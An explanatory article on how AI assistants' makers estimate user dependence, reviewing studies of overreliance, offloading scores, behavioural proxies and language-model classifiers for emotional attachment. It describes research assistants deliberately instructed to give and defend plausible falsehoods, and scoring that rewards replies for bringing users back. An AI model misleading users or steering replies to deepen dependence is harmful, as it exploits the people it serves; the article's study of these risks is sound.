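# AI systems that track how much their users depend on them: protection and exploitation

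## What it means for an AI system to track dependence

AI assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude answer questions, draft text and, for some people, provide company. The firms that run them can use their records of these conversations to estimate how much a particular person depends on the product. A dependence estimate is any score or label that a system assigns to a user's reliance on it, whether for tasks or for comfort.

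A hypothetical office worker has an AI assistant draft replies to clients during the day and pastes them into emails within seconds, too quickly to have read them. Every night at about eleven, she opens the same app to talk about her day. The company's software can detect both habits, and the company could use that knowledge to protect her or to exploit her dependence. It could remind her to check the figures before she sends them and suggest a break after an hour of talk. Or it could send a notification at 10:50 p.m. to keep her coming back, and raise her price at renewal because she will probably pay.

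*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) describes behaviour similar to the pasting habit in an analysis of 1.5 million real conversations with Claude, an assistant made by the AI company Anthropic. Some users asked for romantic messages word for word, apparently sent them with little or no change, and came straight back for the next instruction, often for fifty exchanges or more. Fewer than one conversation in a thousand was an extreme case of handing over personal decisions.

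### Reliance, trust and overreliance

Reliance is the behaviour of acting on an AI system's output or turning to the system for help. Trust is an attitude, and people can have either without the other. *Trust in Automation* (Lee and See, 2004) defines trust as the attitude that an agent will help a person reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and the person has something to lose. An operator may trust a machine and still do the job by hand because switching the machine on takes more effort than it saves. An office worker with a deadline in ten minutes may paste in a draft she half doubts. Since logs record behaviour, a company that tracks its users observes their reliance and can only guess at their trust.

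*Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) defines overreliance as accepting wrong output or delegating to the system what one should not delegate. Lawyers accepted wrong output when they filed a court brief citing six non-existent cases produced by a language model. Someone who lets a chatbot decide whether they should leave a marriage may be delegating too much, even if the advice is sensible.

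Appropriate reliance means accepting an AI system's output when it is right and overriding it when it is wrong. Users can fail at this by accepting an incorrect answer or rejecting a correct one, as Passi, Dhanorkar and Vorvoreanu point out in *Appropriate reliance on GenAI*, a Microsoft synthesis of about fifty papers.

Research on automation treated both overreliance and neglect as failures long before chatbots. In 1997 Parasuraman and Riley called overreliance on automation misuse and neglect of it disuse. They traced much disuse to false alarms, which lead people to ignore later warnings. They used the word abuse for designers and managers automating a function without due regard for its effect on the people who work with it, which they said can lead to both misuse and disuse. Lee and See illustrate misuse with the cruise ship Royal Majesty, whose crew failed to intervene when the automated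 navigation malfunctioned; the ship drifted off course for 24 hours and ran aground. For disuse they cite paper mills where operators rejected automated controllers and undermined their benefits. Lee and See's goal was calibrated trust, meaning trust that matches what the machine can do. By that standard, a tool that reduced every user's reliance would harm some of them.

Judging whether a single case is overreliance is harder than the definitions suggest. Passi and colleagues describe a person who is right 60% of the time at some task and an AI that is right 99.999% of the time. The person is unsure and follows the AI, which turns out to be wrong. This was overreliance if judged by the outcome, but sensible if judged as a strategy. The office worker's pasting is ambiguous in the same way. If the drafts are nearly always right and a mistake does little harm, leaving them unread may be reasonable.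 Ibrahim and colleagues expect overreliance to become a bigger problem as models improve, because the errors that remain in a very capable system are harder to spot and more convincingly written. Both points seem right, and together they mean that the same behaviour can be prudent on most days and harmful when a serious error goes unnoticed.

Dependence can also have a slower effect that cannot be seen in any single answer. Ibrahim and colleagues use the word "overdependence" only for a lasting pattern in which a person substitutes the system for their own judgment and learning. A user who received only correct answers, and so never accepted a wrong one, could still lose the ability to work without the system. How bad this is depends on the skill. Sharma and colleagues do not think someone loses power by forgetting how to navigate by the stars if they have GPS instead. Ibrahim and colleagues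 say much the same of mental arithmetic and calculators, but argue that language models put broader capacities at risk, such as critical reasoning and writing, and are not yet reliable enough across those areas to make up for the loss.

### Emotional reliance

Emotional reliance means turning to an AI system for comfort, company or help in managing feelings. In *From Reliance to Overreliance*, Nguyen, Li and colleagues (2026) insist that it is not a problem in itself. They explain that overreliance on a task begins when the user accepts a wrong answer, but this test doesn't work for emotional reliance because there is no correct answer to check a comforting reply against. Setting a limit by quantity would mean deciding how much comfort from a machine is too much, and nobody has a principled way to do that.

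They look at the character of the reliance instead. Emotional reliance becomes overreliance when it is compulsive or exclusive, or when it reduces the user's autonomy. The office worker's nightly talks do not currently meet that description, but they would begin to if she tried to stop and could not, or gave up seeing friends to make room for them. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) similarly distinguishes healthy engagement with ChatGPT from signs of exclusive attachment at the expense of real-world relationships, well-being or obligations.

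Any line between acceptable reliance and overreliance reflects a view about how people ought to live. Nguyen and colleagues concede that labeling a pattern as overreliance, as their own scheme does, can encode assumptions about where people should seek support, and that the label may burden most those who have few other places to find it. The objection is serious, and it applies to every estimate of emotional dependence, however accurate the software.

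Task reliance and emotional reliance also need to be measured separately. Tran, El-Haj and colleagues (2026), in *Developing and Validating the Spanish Version of the Large Language Models Dependency Scale*, gave 386 adults in Spain a questionnaire of twelve statements. Six concern tasks and decisions, such as "Without it, I feel less confident when making decisions". The other six concern company, such as "It helps me feel less alone when I need to talk to someone". The squared correlation between the two traits was 0.32, so one accounts for roughly a third of the variation in the other. A statistical model with two traits fitted the answers only moderately well, but far better than a model with one. The participants all used an assistant almost daily or felt dependent on one, so the overlap may differ among casual users. The distinction matters because a prompt to check facts would do little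 for someone who uses a chatbot to relieve loneliness. Tran and colleagues observe that on a scale with a single total, that person can get the same score as someone who uses a chatbot intensively to save time.

### Four steps from signal to action

Every system that tracks dependence has four steps: signals, estimate, storage and access, and action.

Signals are the raw observations of what a user does and writes. They include how quickly she moves on after an answer, whether she edits it, when she visits and for how long, and what she writes about the assistant.

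The estimate is a score or label derived from the signals. Sharma and colleagues had a language model rate conversations for "reliance and dependency" on four levels. At the lowest level, the assistant is one tool among many and the person functions normally without it. The mild level covers habitual checking, or some discomfort when the assistant is missing. At the moderate level, the person has difficulty functioning without it, and at the severe level, they cannot function without it at all. The scale measures how people cope without the assistant, so a programmer who uses it ten hours a day can still be at the lowest level. Nguyen and colleagues advise against a single number and recommend separate scores for dependence, deference to the assistant's judgment, and exclusivity, because each reflects a different mechanism.

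Whoever estimates a user's dependence also decides how long to keep the estimate, whether to attach the user's name to it, and who can look it up. Sharma and colleagues reported their estimates as rates across many conversations and as summaries of clusters, which identify nobody. A company could instead save the same ratings in each customer's account, where the safety team, the marketing team, or both could read them.

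Action is whatever the company then does, including sending the notification at ten to eleven. OpenAI added reminders to take breaks during long sessions and trained its model to encourage contact with other people when a conversation shows signs of emotional reliance.

Purpose enters only at the last two steps. A company may choose its signals with a purpose in mind, but that choice does not bind it later. It can use the same score, showing that the office worker is highly dependent, to design a break reminder or a price rise. Estimating dependence is therefore a dual-use capability, meaning that it can serve to protect users or to exploit them. Nguyen and colleagues, who aim to protect users, warn that safety monitoring could itself become surveillance if companies keep the signals as lasting profiles or repurpose them to optimise engagement (measured use of a product). But the risks to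 users that they describe develop inside intimate conversations, and nobody can detect those risks without examining the conversations.

An estimate of users' dependence can be accurate enough for marketing well before it is accurate enough for protecting them, because errors in marketing usually do less harm. If software wrongly labels a user as overreliant and interrupts a relationship she finds supportive, it hurts her, and Nguyen and colleagues want stronger evidence for more intrusive responses. A mistake in a retention campaign usually wastes only one notification.

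### One prediction under two objectives

Suppose the assistant has two candidate replies to one of the office worker's late messages, and software must choose between them. For each reply it has a task value, meaning how well the reply deals with what she asked, and a predicted chance that she will return the next day. The score is

score = task value + *w* × chance of return

where *w* is a weight that the company sets. In the first version of the system *w* is 1, so the chance of return counts in a reply's favour. In the second it is −0.5, so half the chance of return counts against it. All the numbers are invented.

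| | Task value | Chance of return | Score when *w* = 1 | Score when *w* = −0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Response A | 0.70 | 0.50 | 1.20 | 0.45 |
| Response B | 0.60 | 0.70 | 1.30 | 0.25 |

B wins when the chance of return is added, although it is the worse answer. A wins when half of that chance is subtracted. The prediction is the same in both versions. Subtracting all of it also leaves A ahead, by 0.20 to −0.10. The result depends on the sign of the weight and, when the weight is positive, on its size. A beats B whenever *w* is below 0.5, so a company that gave return visits a small positive weight would still send the better answer. Above 0.5, B's higher chance of return outweighs its lower quality, and the company would send the worse one.

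Protection can also make answers worse. Suppose there is a third response, C, with a task value of 0.75 and a chance of return of 0.80. A system that ignored return visits would choose C, the best answer of the three. The protective version scores C at 0.35 and sends A instead, so the user gets a slightly worse answer for the sake of her independence. The formula cannot determine whether she would agree to that trade.

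Real ranking systems have this form. When the social network X published the code for its main feed in January 2026, CGTN's *X open-sources feed algorithm, with AI-driven scoring at its core* (2026) described scoring designed to boost likes and minimise blocks. PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops* explains that the code predicts how likely a user is to take each of a list of actions on a post, then combines the predictions, with positive weights for wanted actions and negative weights for unwanted ones. Social Media Today put the weight on a predicted report at −234 and on a predicted block at −31. X predicts reactions to posts rather than dependence, but the arithmetic is the same as in the example.

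The example's biggest simplification is using the chance of return as a measure of dependence. Companies often track return visits, which are easy to count, but people also come back to things that are good for them. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), the document in which Anthropic describes the character it wants its models to have, asks them to give weight to a user's long-term flourishing as well as immediate interests. In a passage quoted in *Claude's constitution is an excellent guide for humans too*, it says that people return to a trusted friend because the friend provides real value, not because they feel compelled to. *Early Signals of Problematic AI Use* (2026) reports that how often people used AI predicted problematic use even with competing factors held constant, but that what they sought from it, and whether they used it for emotional purposes,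 mattered more. The office worker's visit count would be the same if she opened the app every night at eleven to study for an accounting exam.

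## Measuring whether users accept wrong answers

To find out whether people rely too much on an AI system, researchers usually give them questions with known answers and make sure that some of the AI's advice is wrong. Two rates follow from counting:

overreliance = wrong advice accepted ÷ wrong advice shown

underreliance = right advice rejected ÷ right advice shown

Suppose the office worker checks 100 invoices and marks each one correct or faulty, with an AI system's verdict beside it. The AI is right about 80 invoices and wrong about 20. She accepts 72 of the 80 right verdicts and 15 of the 20 wrong ones. She agrees with the AI 87% of the time, which looks reasonable for a fairly good system, and her underreliance is only 10% (8 ÷ 80), but her overreliance is 75% (15 ÷ 20). The agreement rate obscures her overreliance because most of the advice was right, and this problem gets worse as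 systems improve. If the AI were right about 99 invoices, a user who accepted every verdict would have an agreement rate only one percentage point higher than a user who rejected just the wrong one.

A high overreliance rate does not prove that she should follow the AI less. With only two possible verdicts, rejecting a wrong one gives the right answer, so she finishes with 72 + 5 = 77 right. If she had accepted every verdict, she would have had 80 right, with overreliance of 100%. *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues, 2023) explains that if the AI's errors are random, nobody can spot them, and people do best by always following the AI if it is more accurate than they are on average. Judging case by case helps only if the errors have a pattern that people can learn to recognise.

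### The answer before the advice

The overreliance rate also mixes up two kinds of mistake. The office worker may have accepted a wrong verdict because the AI changed her mind, or because she would have made the same error alone. Schemmer and colleagues think the difference matters ethically, and they separate the two by having people answer before they see the advice and again afterwards. They leave out the cases where the first answer already matches the advice. As *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) also points out, nobody can tell in those cases whether the person relied on the AI or simply agreed with it. Two ratios remain:

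relative AI reliance = wrong first answers corrected after right advice ÷ wrong first answers that met right advice

relative self-reliance = right first answers kept despite wrong advice ÷ right first answers that met wrong advice

The office worker's 100 invoices might divide like this:

| Her first answer | AI's verdict | Invoices | Right in the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 60 | 60 |
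| Wrong | Right | 20 | 12 |
| Right | Wrong | 10 | 5 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 10 | 0 |

Her relative AI reliance is 12 ÷ 20, or 0.6, and her relative self-reliance is 5 ÷ 10, or 0.5. Of the 15 wrong verdicts she accepted, she had reached ten by herself, and she switched from a right answer to the AI's wrong one in the other five. The advice raised her score from 70 to 77.

Whether this counts as relying too much depends on the test. Schemmer and colleagues call reliance appropriate when the person and the AI together beat either one alone, and she fails because the AI alone scores 80. *Neither Replacement nor Panacea* (Figliè, Caputo and colleagues, 2026) lists three other tests in use. One compares her acceptance rate with the system's accuracy, and she fails it because 87% is more than 80%. Another compares how often she accepts wrong advice and right advice, and she passes because she accepts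 wrong advice less often (75% against 90%). The third makes the same comparison but counts only advice that contradicted her first answer, and she passes that too (50% against 60%).

*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) argues that the usual definition of appropriate reliance lacks a statistical basis and can lead to contradictions. It proposes measuring how often people follow advice separately from how well they tell good advice from bad. The office worker's problem is telling good advice from bad. Most of the verdicts she accepts are right, so if she rejected more of them without getting better at spotting the wrong ones, her score would fall.

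*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) shows why it is useful to measure reliance on wrong advice separately from reliance on correct advice. In its experiment, adding written explanations to AI advice raised appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another, but did not help participants catch errors. When the advice was wrong, participants overrode it and got the answer right 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% of the time with them, a difference well within chance.

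Researchers have not settled on one measure. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments and found that ten used rates of over- and underreliance and ten used Schemmer's before-and-after approach. The other two measured whether the AI's influence on the final decision was beneficial or harmful. The most common measure, used in 16 of the experiments, was the accuracy of the final answer, which doesn't show whether users judged the advice well or just followed a good system. Twenty of the 22 experiments tested novices, often crowd workers on tasks outside their expertise, and seven used a simulated AI. The laboratory figures are therefore an uncertain guide to how an accountant treats AI advice about her own clients.

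### Why a deployed product needs proxies

A company running an assistant for the public cannot calculate any of these ratios. It does not know which of its answers are wrong, and it seldom sees what users would have answered alone, because people tend to ask before they have an answer. Many requests also have no single right answer. A draft email, for example, can be accurate but too blunt and slightly out of date. Raees and Papangelis note that researchers developed the measures mostly for classification, where a person accepts or rejects a verdict, and that text generators may need different ones.

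Asking users how much they rely on the assistant is a poor substitute for observing their behavior. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), self-reported reliance had a correlation of 0.425 with how often people followed the AI's advice, so it explained about 18% of the variation. That is useful for research on groups but leaves most of the difference between individuals unexplained.

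When no one knows which of an AI's answers are wrong, an organisation can plant errors itself. Hunter, Moulange and colleagues (2024) propose doing this at work in *Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills*, much as companies send staff fake scam emails to see who clicks. Someone secretly adds a mistake to the AI's output, and users pass if they notice and reject it. This step can be automated. When Hunter and colleagues instructed GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, to mislead, it gave a convincing wrong answer to a question about heart sounds that it normally answers correctly.

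Hunter and colleagues discuss the dangers of these drills at length. A doctor might act on the planted mistake, so managers must keep drills away from emergencies, and in settings such as nuclear command they should run them only in a training environment. Staff may become anxious, start distrusting good advice, or move to AI tools that nobody monitors. An employer can manage these problems if it can step in before an email reaches a patient. The maker of a consumer chatbot usually cannot step in, and it would be knowingly giving its customers false answers.

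The remaining option is to use proxies, meaning behaviour that tends to accompany overreliance. *Modeling AI Overreliance as a Complex Adaptive System* (2026), a simulation, treats accepting answers without checking them as a behavioural proxy and reserves the strict measure of error for an observer who knows the truth.

### Clicks, scrolling and pasting

The most detailed search for such proxies comes from Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models*. They recruited 77 people through two universities, with an average age of 22, and gave them a chat assistant built on OpenAI's GPT-4. The researchers had instructed the assistant to include plausible falsehoods and to defend them if anyone objected. Participants did three tasks, with 15 minutes for each attempt:

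- In the quiz, they ranked 15 items by their importance for survival on the moon or in a desert, once with the assistant and once without. The overreliance score was how much worse they did with it, rescaled to run from 0 to 1.
- In the summary task, they condensed a 700-word article about sneezing. The assistant's version contained 11 planted errors, and the score was the share of them that survived in the participant's summary.
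- In the trip task, they collected details for a visit to Copenhagen and could check them on the web. The score was the share of 20 planted falsehoods, such as wrong admission prices, that ended up in the plan.

Unlike the overreliance rate, the last two scores include every planted error in the denominator, even those the participant never saw. A person who asked the assistant very little could therefore score well without catching any errors.

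A browser extension logged mouse movements, clicks, scrolling, typing, deleting, highlighting, copying, pasting, pauses of more than three seconds and switches to other tabs. After discarding incomplete logs, Liu and colleagues had 62 logs for the quiz, 70 for the summary and 60 for the trip. They cut each session into overlapping windows of 10 to 60 seconds and turned every action into 37 numbers recording its type, its time, the page it happened on and details such as the length of a pasted text. They then trained an autoencoder, a type of neural network, to compress each window into 64 numbers from which it could rebuild the original sequence. Windows with similar behaviour get similar numbers, so a clustering algorithm can group them without anyone deciding in advance what overreliance looks like.

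This gave 154 clusters. The researchers kept the 54 in which overreliance scores were similar in the data used to build the clusters and in data held back for testing. In 18 of those, scores were significantly higher or lower than in the rest of the data. From them the researchers drew five patterns:

| Behaviour | Task | With high overreliance | With low overreliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying and pasting | Trip | Five or six times a minute, often whole paragraphs, unedited | One to three times a minute, sometimes with edits afterwards |
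| Reading the task first | Summary, trip | Never appeared | Scrolling and pausing on the task page at the start |
| Going back to the assistant's answer | Quiz | Three or four page switches in ten seconds, one look per ranking | Reading the answer, then ranking independently |
| Moving around the page | Summary | Fast, rough scrolling, then a long copy or paste | Clicking on exact spots, typing and deleting |
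| Pausing before a prompt | Quiz | A long pause, then typing and rewriting a question | Never appeared |

The strength of these associations is unclear. Liu and colleagues give no correlation coefficients and say they have too little data to build a predictive model. Two thirds of the clusters they kept had no significant link with overreliance in either direction. The pattern of frequent page switching is based on only seven people, and the pattern of pauses on nine. Every window is also assigned its participant's score for the whole task, so a cluster can show how people who kept many errors often behaved, but not whether they were accepting an error at that moment.

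The link between copying and worse scores is partly a result of the study's design. If an assistant's text is full of planted errors and the score counts errors in the final plan, people who paste more of the text will tend to score worse. If the assistant were nearly always right, copying would mostly save time.

The pauses are the most surprising result because they look like doubt. Participants stopped, then asked questions like "But there is no air on the moon?", and one said the assistant "convinced me". The researchers interpret this as noticing a problem but failing to check it elsewhere. But participants could not use outside sources during the quiz, and the assistant was instructed to defend its false ranking. Outside the laboratory, a careful user might well find the mistake by questioning the answer.

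Liu and colleagues warn that time pressure, low motivation and lack of expertise can produce the same behaviour as overreliance. They also told participants to use the assistant and take the experiment seriously, or risk a pay cut. Some participants may have been pasting to follow these instructions before time ran out.

### Counting the work saved

Padmakumar, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *Offloading Score*, measure something different: how much of a job a person hands over to AI. They record someone at work and use software to turn the recording into a list of steps. For each step that involved AI, a language model writes out the steps an average person would have taken without it. If the real job took *n* steps and the imagined one takes *m*, then

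offloading score = (*m* − *n*) ÷ *m*

Suppose a programmer takes 100 steps, 15 of them with AI, and those 15 would have taken 65 steps by hand. Then *m* is 85 + 65 = 150 and the score is 50 ÷ 150, or 0.33. In one real case, a participant accepted the AI's changes to make a page fit a phone screen. The model replaced that single step with nine, including finding the right files, editing the layout and running tests.

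The researchers paid 40 freelance programmers to build small web applications with any AI tools they liked. Half had one hour and half had four. Earlier research had found that people rely on tools more under time pressure, so a valid measure of reliance should be higher in the one-hour group. The offloading score averaged 0.451 in that group and 0.308 in the four-hour group. The share of code written by AI was also higher in the one-hour group, but the difference was not statistically significant, and self-reported mental effort was almost identical in the two groups.

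A high offloading score means that the AI did much of the work, which may be what the user wanted. To test whether the score was linked to harm, Padmakumar and colleagues asked each programmer ten questions about how their own code worked. They counted an average mark of at least 0.33, equivalent to "partially correct", as good enough understanding. The correlation between the offloading score and reaching that mark was −0.145, compared with −0.101 for the best of the simpler measures.

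Both figures are very small. A correlation of −0.145 accounts for about 2% of the variation, and with 40 people it is compatible with no relationship (the 95% interval runs from roughly −0.44 to 0.17). If both measures followed a bell curve, a company that predicted below-average recall for everyone with an above-average offloading score would be right about 55% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss.

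The correlation strengthens to −0.440 when the researchers exclude a cluster of about 30% of the participants, who offloaded a lot and still understood their code. From the remaining participants, they derive a threshold offloading score beyond which recall generally falls below 0.33. They suggest applying this threshold to new users whose understanding hasn't been tested.

This is the weakest step in the argument, because the researchers excluded the people who contradict the rule and identified them partly by their recall, which the threshold is supposed to predict. The excluded cluster may really differ from the other users. Five of its members said they had used AI for features they did not know how to build, and one described planning back and forth with it. In the group with high scores and poor recall, by contrast, four of the seven who explained their tool use said they could have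 done the work themselves and used AI out of habit or for speed. But a company that sees only a high score cannot tell which kind of user it has. One person in the excluded cluster scored 0.65 and still understood the code well enough.

The score also doesn't account for users' expertise. The comparison is with an average person, so an expert who would have needed two steps and a beginner who would have needed twenty can get the same score. A low score doesn't show good judgment, since both low scorers the researchers interviewed said they would have used AI more if they had known what it could do.

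### What these signals can support

Behavioural signals are better suited to comparing groups than to judging a person, for example by labelling a customer's account, because individual errors partly cancel out in an average. The offloading score separated 20 hurried programmers from 20 unhurried ones, and a company could use something similar to learn whether a new design makes its users hand over more work.

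One person's heavy pasting is at most a reason to look more closely. Whether the office worker's unread drafts are a problem depends on how often they are wrong and how much harm a mistake would do, and the log contains neither. A signal this weak might justify showing her a reminder she can ignore, or cautiously tailoring help to her apparent overreliance, but not restricting her access or reporting her to her manager.

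Better measurement also requires seeing more of what users do. A chatbot company can log copying on its own page, but it normally can't see whether a user edits the text after pasting it elsewhere. Liu and colleagues could see these edits only because their extension also watched the page where participants did the task. A company that makes the email program or browser as well as the assistant could similarly see them.

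Logs this detailed contain far more than information about reliance. Liu and colleagues joined the characters people typed into strings, so a sentence that someone wrote and then deleted could remain in the record, along with the pause before it. In an office, the timing of actions and pauses would also show how hard each employee works. Padmakumar and colleagues used a recorder that captured every keyboard and mouse action and took screenshots, which include whatever else is open, such as a private message or a password. Their recordings also showed which AI products each person used. A simple search for product names identified the main tool in each job, with Claude and ChatGPT accounting for 70%. A company trying to keep its customers could use the same search to find which ones had started using a competitor.

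## Detecting emotional dependence in conversations

People often express emotional dependence in words, though it is hard to see in their clicks and pasting. The office worker might tell her assistant that nobody else understands her, or apologise for staying away for a week. To find such remarks among millions of conversations, companies and researchers have a second language model read the text and answer questions about it.

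### Questions for a labelling model

Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, wrote 25 such questions for two studies by OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab. One question is whether the assistant used a pet name like "honey" or "sweetie". The labelling model receives a stretch of conversation with the last message marked and answers yes, no or unsure for that message, using the earlier ones only as context. Other questions cover whether the user is seeking support, expressing affection or attributing human qualities to the assistant.

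Most conversations have little emotional content, so the researchers saved computing time by starting with five broad questions about each whole conversation. These cover loneliness, vulnerability, problematic use, self-esteem and possible dependence on the assistant for validation or support. A narrower question follows only if the answer to a related broad one is yes, so anything the broad questions miss goes undetected.

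Sharma and colleagues also screened conversations first. A small model discarded irrelevant ones, such as coding help, and a larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, rated the rest from "none" to "severe" on seven scales. These included the reliance scale described earlier and an attachment scale, which ran from a purely practical relationship to a user who writes "I don't know who I am without you". The screen discarded just over 10% of the conversations with anything moderate or severe in them.

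The most detailed instructions come from Nguyen and colleagues, who extracted 14 behaviours from 44 published studies and wrote a separate prompt for each. Every prompt defines one behaviour, explains how it differs from similar ones and gives rules for doubtful cases. For example, a user who treats the AI's personal advice as credible shows "parasocial trust", while one who lets it decide whether her feelings are justified shows "emotional deference".

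| | Text judged at one time | Answer | Check on the labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phang and colleagues | A message, an exchange or a whole conversation | Yes, no or unsure, for 25 signs | A small set of internal examples; survey answers from about 400 users |
| Sharma and colleagues | A whole conversation | Four levels of severity, on seven scales | Human ratings |
| Nguyen and colleagues | One message, with up to five before and five after | Yes or no, for 14 behaviours | Three to five human readers per conversation |

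The amount of text limits what a model can find. From eleven messages, it can tell that a user calls the assistant her only friend, but not that she deleted the app last week and reinstalled it two days later, unless she mentions it. Sharma and colleagues could read whole conversations, but for privacy reasons only one at a time. If the office worker started a new chat every night, their method would treat her chats as unrelated conversations, each perhaps only mildly worrying.

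Phang and colleagues could follow people over time because they attached the labels to internal account identifiers. For heavy users with at least 14 days of activity, they calculated the share of each day's conversations that received a given label and fitted a straight line to it. The share was flat or falling for most of these users and rose for a small group. The researchers could not tell whether the chatbot or something in these users' lives caused the rise. OpenAI says that recognising risk that becomes clear only over time is a difficult, long-term challenge. Its work on the problem has so far covered self-harm and harm to others.

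### Agreement with human readers

Nguyen and colleagues tested their labels on conversations from Character.AI and Replika, two apps for chatting with artificial companions. Users had donated the transcripts to an earlier study. The researchers removed those that consisted only of role-played stories, which left 114 conversations from 110 adults. Each reader marked the behaviours independently, and a mark counted if most readers made it.

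The researchers measured the readers' initial agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. The median for the 14 behaviours was 0.73, which is respectable for such a subjective task. The lowest value, 0.53, was for compulsive return, where a user reports being unable to stop or cut down. This lower agreement is a concern because compulsion is part of the researchers' definition of emotional overreliance.

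The researchers then compared three openly available language models with the human marks. For each behaviour they calculated precision, the share of the model's flags that were right, and recall, the share of real cases that it found. A common way to combine the two is

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

A detector passed if its F1 was at least 0.70 and the average of its F1 scores for messages with and without the behaviour was at least 0.80. Twelve of the 14 behaviours had a detector that passed. Scores reached 0.957 for claims that the AI was uniquely understanding or irreplaceable, and 0.931 for emotional deference.

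The two failures were compulsive return and statements that the user no longer needed to talk to other people. No model detected either, but there was only one message of the first kind and five of the second, so the test is weak evidence of whether a model could learn to spot them. Some of the successes are just as uncertain. For example, a perfect score for messages about feeling less alone is based on seven messages from four conversations.

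The scores are also somewhat inflated because Nguyen and colleagues tried 24 combinations of model, prompt and settings for each behaviour and used the best result. For treating the AI as part of one's identity, F1 ranged from 0 to 0.909 across combinations. With so few examples, some combinations will do well by luck, so a company choosing one in advance should expect worse results.

Sharma and colleagues report that over 95% of their model's ratings fell within one level of the human rating. This is a lenient test on a four-level scale, because a model that always answered "mild" would pass on every conversation that people had rated none, mild or moderate. The figure shows that the model rarely made large errors, but not how well it distinguished a pleasant habit from a relationship that was replacing human ones.

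### Agreement with users' own accounts

Human readers work from the same text as the model, so they can make the same mistakes. Asking users about themselves provides a different check. In November 2024, OpenAI received 4,076 responses to a short survey of ChatGPT users. Of these, 2,333 came from randomly selected users of the app's voice mode and 1,743 from heavy users, who had been among the top 1,000 by number of voice messages on at least one day. Heavy users were slightly more likely to consider ChatGPT a friend and to be distressed by changes in its voice or personality, but only a minority of either group called it a friend.

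Phang and colleagues could compare survey answers with conversation labels for about 400 respondents. People who agreed that ChatGPT was a friend had more conversations labelled as showing signs of loneliness, vulnerability or possible dependence. The labels therefore reflect, at least on average, something that users recognise in themselves. The comparison doesn't show how many attached users the labels miss, or how many flagged users would reject the description. Users can also think of a chatbot as a friend without depending on it.

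The researchers also ran their classifiers on more than three million ChatGPT conversations without anyone reading them. Among roughly 6,000 heavy users, most triggered a typical classifier in fewer than 1% of their conversations, while a few triggered it in more than half. An average across all users would hide this small group.

OpenAI and MIT ran a 28-day trial to find out how chatbot use affects people. They recruited 2,539 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day, and 981 completed the trial. The researchers randomly assigned each participant to text, a neutral voice or a more engaging voice, and to personal topics, impersonal topics or a free choice of topic. They used questionnaires to measure loneliness, contact with other people, emotional dependence and problematic use.

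The heaviest users ended the trial with less social contact and more emotional dependence. The New York Times reported that the people with the worst outcomes were those who used ChatGPT the most. This describes the result accurately, but the trial can't show that heavy use caused the outcomes, because participants chose how much to use ChatGPT beyond the minimum. The correlation between time spent and change in social contact was −0.217, which accounts for about 5% of the variation. People with less social contact at the start also used ChatGPT a little more. On average, participants finished less lonely and less sociable than they began, but every group used a chatbot, so nobody knows whether the same would have happened without one.

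In ordinary traffic, most emotional cues appeared three to ten times as often in voice conversations as in text. Phang and colleagues conclude that people who want emotional contact probably choose voice, because participants randomly assigned to voice showed no clear increase in these cues. With time spent held constant, voice users reported less loneliness and dependence than text users.

Two other results suggest that emotional talk is not reliable evidence of dependence. Participants assigned to personal topics triggered the classifiers more often, yet with time held constant they reported less emotional dependence than those who chose their own topics, though this difference faded with longer use. People who were lonelier at the start also triggered the classifiers more often, but the researchers saw no similar pattern for those who had scored higher on emotional dependence early in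 the trial. The classifiers may be better at finding lonely people who talk about their feelings than at finding people who depend on the chatbot.

Phang and colleagues treat the labels as descriptive statistics and do not claim high precision for individual conversations. They also note that their main method flags a whole conversation if any single message triggers a classifier, which biases it toward more false alarms in longer conversations.

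### How common the signs are

Published rates of emotional dependence range from more than half to a few hundredths of a percent, mostly because the researchers counted different things.

| Source | What was counted | Sign | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nguyen and colleagues | Donated companion-app conversations | At least one of 14 behaviours | 63.2% |
| Nguyen and colleagues | The same conversations | Relational harm | 10.5% |
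| OpenAI | ChatGPT users active in a given week | Potentially heightened emotional attachment | 0.15% |
| Anthropic | Claude conversations | Severe attachment | 0.08% |
| Anthropic | Claude conversations | Severe reliance or dependency | 0.04% |

The 63.2% is not a rate of overreliance. Of the 14 behaviours, treating the AI as a companion appeared in the most conversations, 58 of the 72 that contained any behaviour. The most frequent behaviour was talking about one's private life. Nguyen and colleagues consider neither harmful in itself, and both are close to normal use of a companion app. Behaviours nearer to the definition of overreliance were much rarer. Five conversations contained a claim that the AI was uniquely supportive, and one contained a report of compulsive return. Fewer than one in ten user messages showed any of the 14 behaviours, and 61% of those messages came from just five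 conversations.

Relational harm means an adverse effect that arises within or through the relationship with the AI. The readers found it in 12 conversations. Much of it consisted of bad feelings. When one man told his Replika companion that his wife was cheating on him, it asked his name, which left him feeling ignored and heartbroken. More serious effects were rare, with two instances of lost autonomy and one divorce. Dependency itself counted as a harm and made up 19 of the 117 instances, so some of the overlap that the study reports between emotional reliance and harm is true by definition.

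Sharma and colleagues studied 1.5 million Claude conversations from one week in December 2025, a sample that covered far more ordinary use. They mainly studied disempowerment, which they define as a person coming to hold inaccurate beliefs, making value judgments that are not really their own, or acting against their values. A transcript rarely shows what someone truly values or does afterwards, so the researchers mostly measured the potential for these outcomes. They found severe potential for inaccurate beliefs in about one conversation in 1,300, for value judgments that were not the person's own in one in 2,100, and for actions against the person's values in one in 6,000. The potential was more common in conversations rated higher for attachment or reliance.

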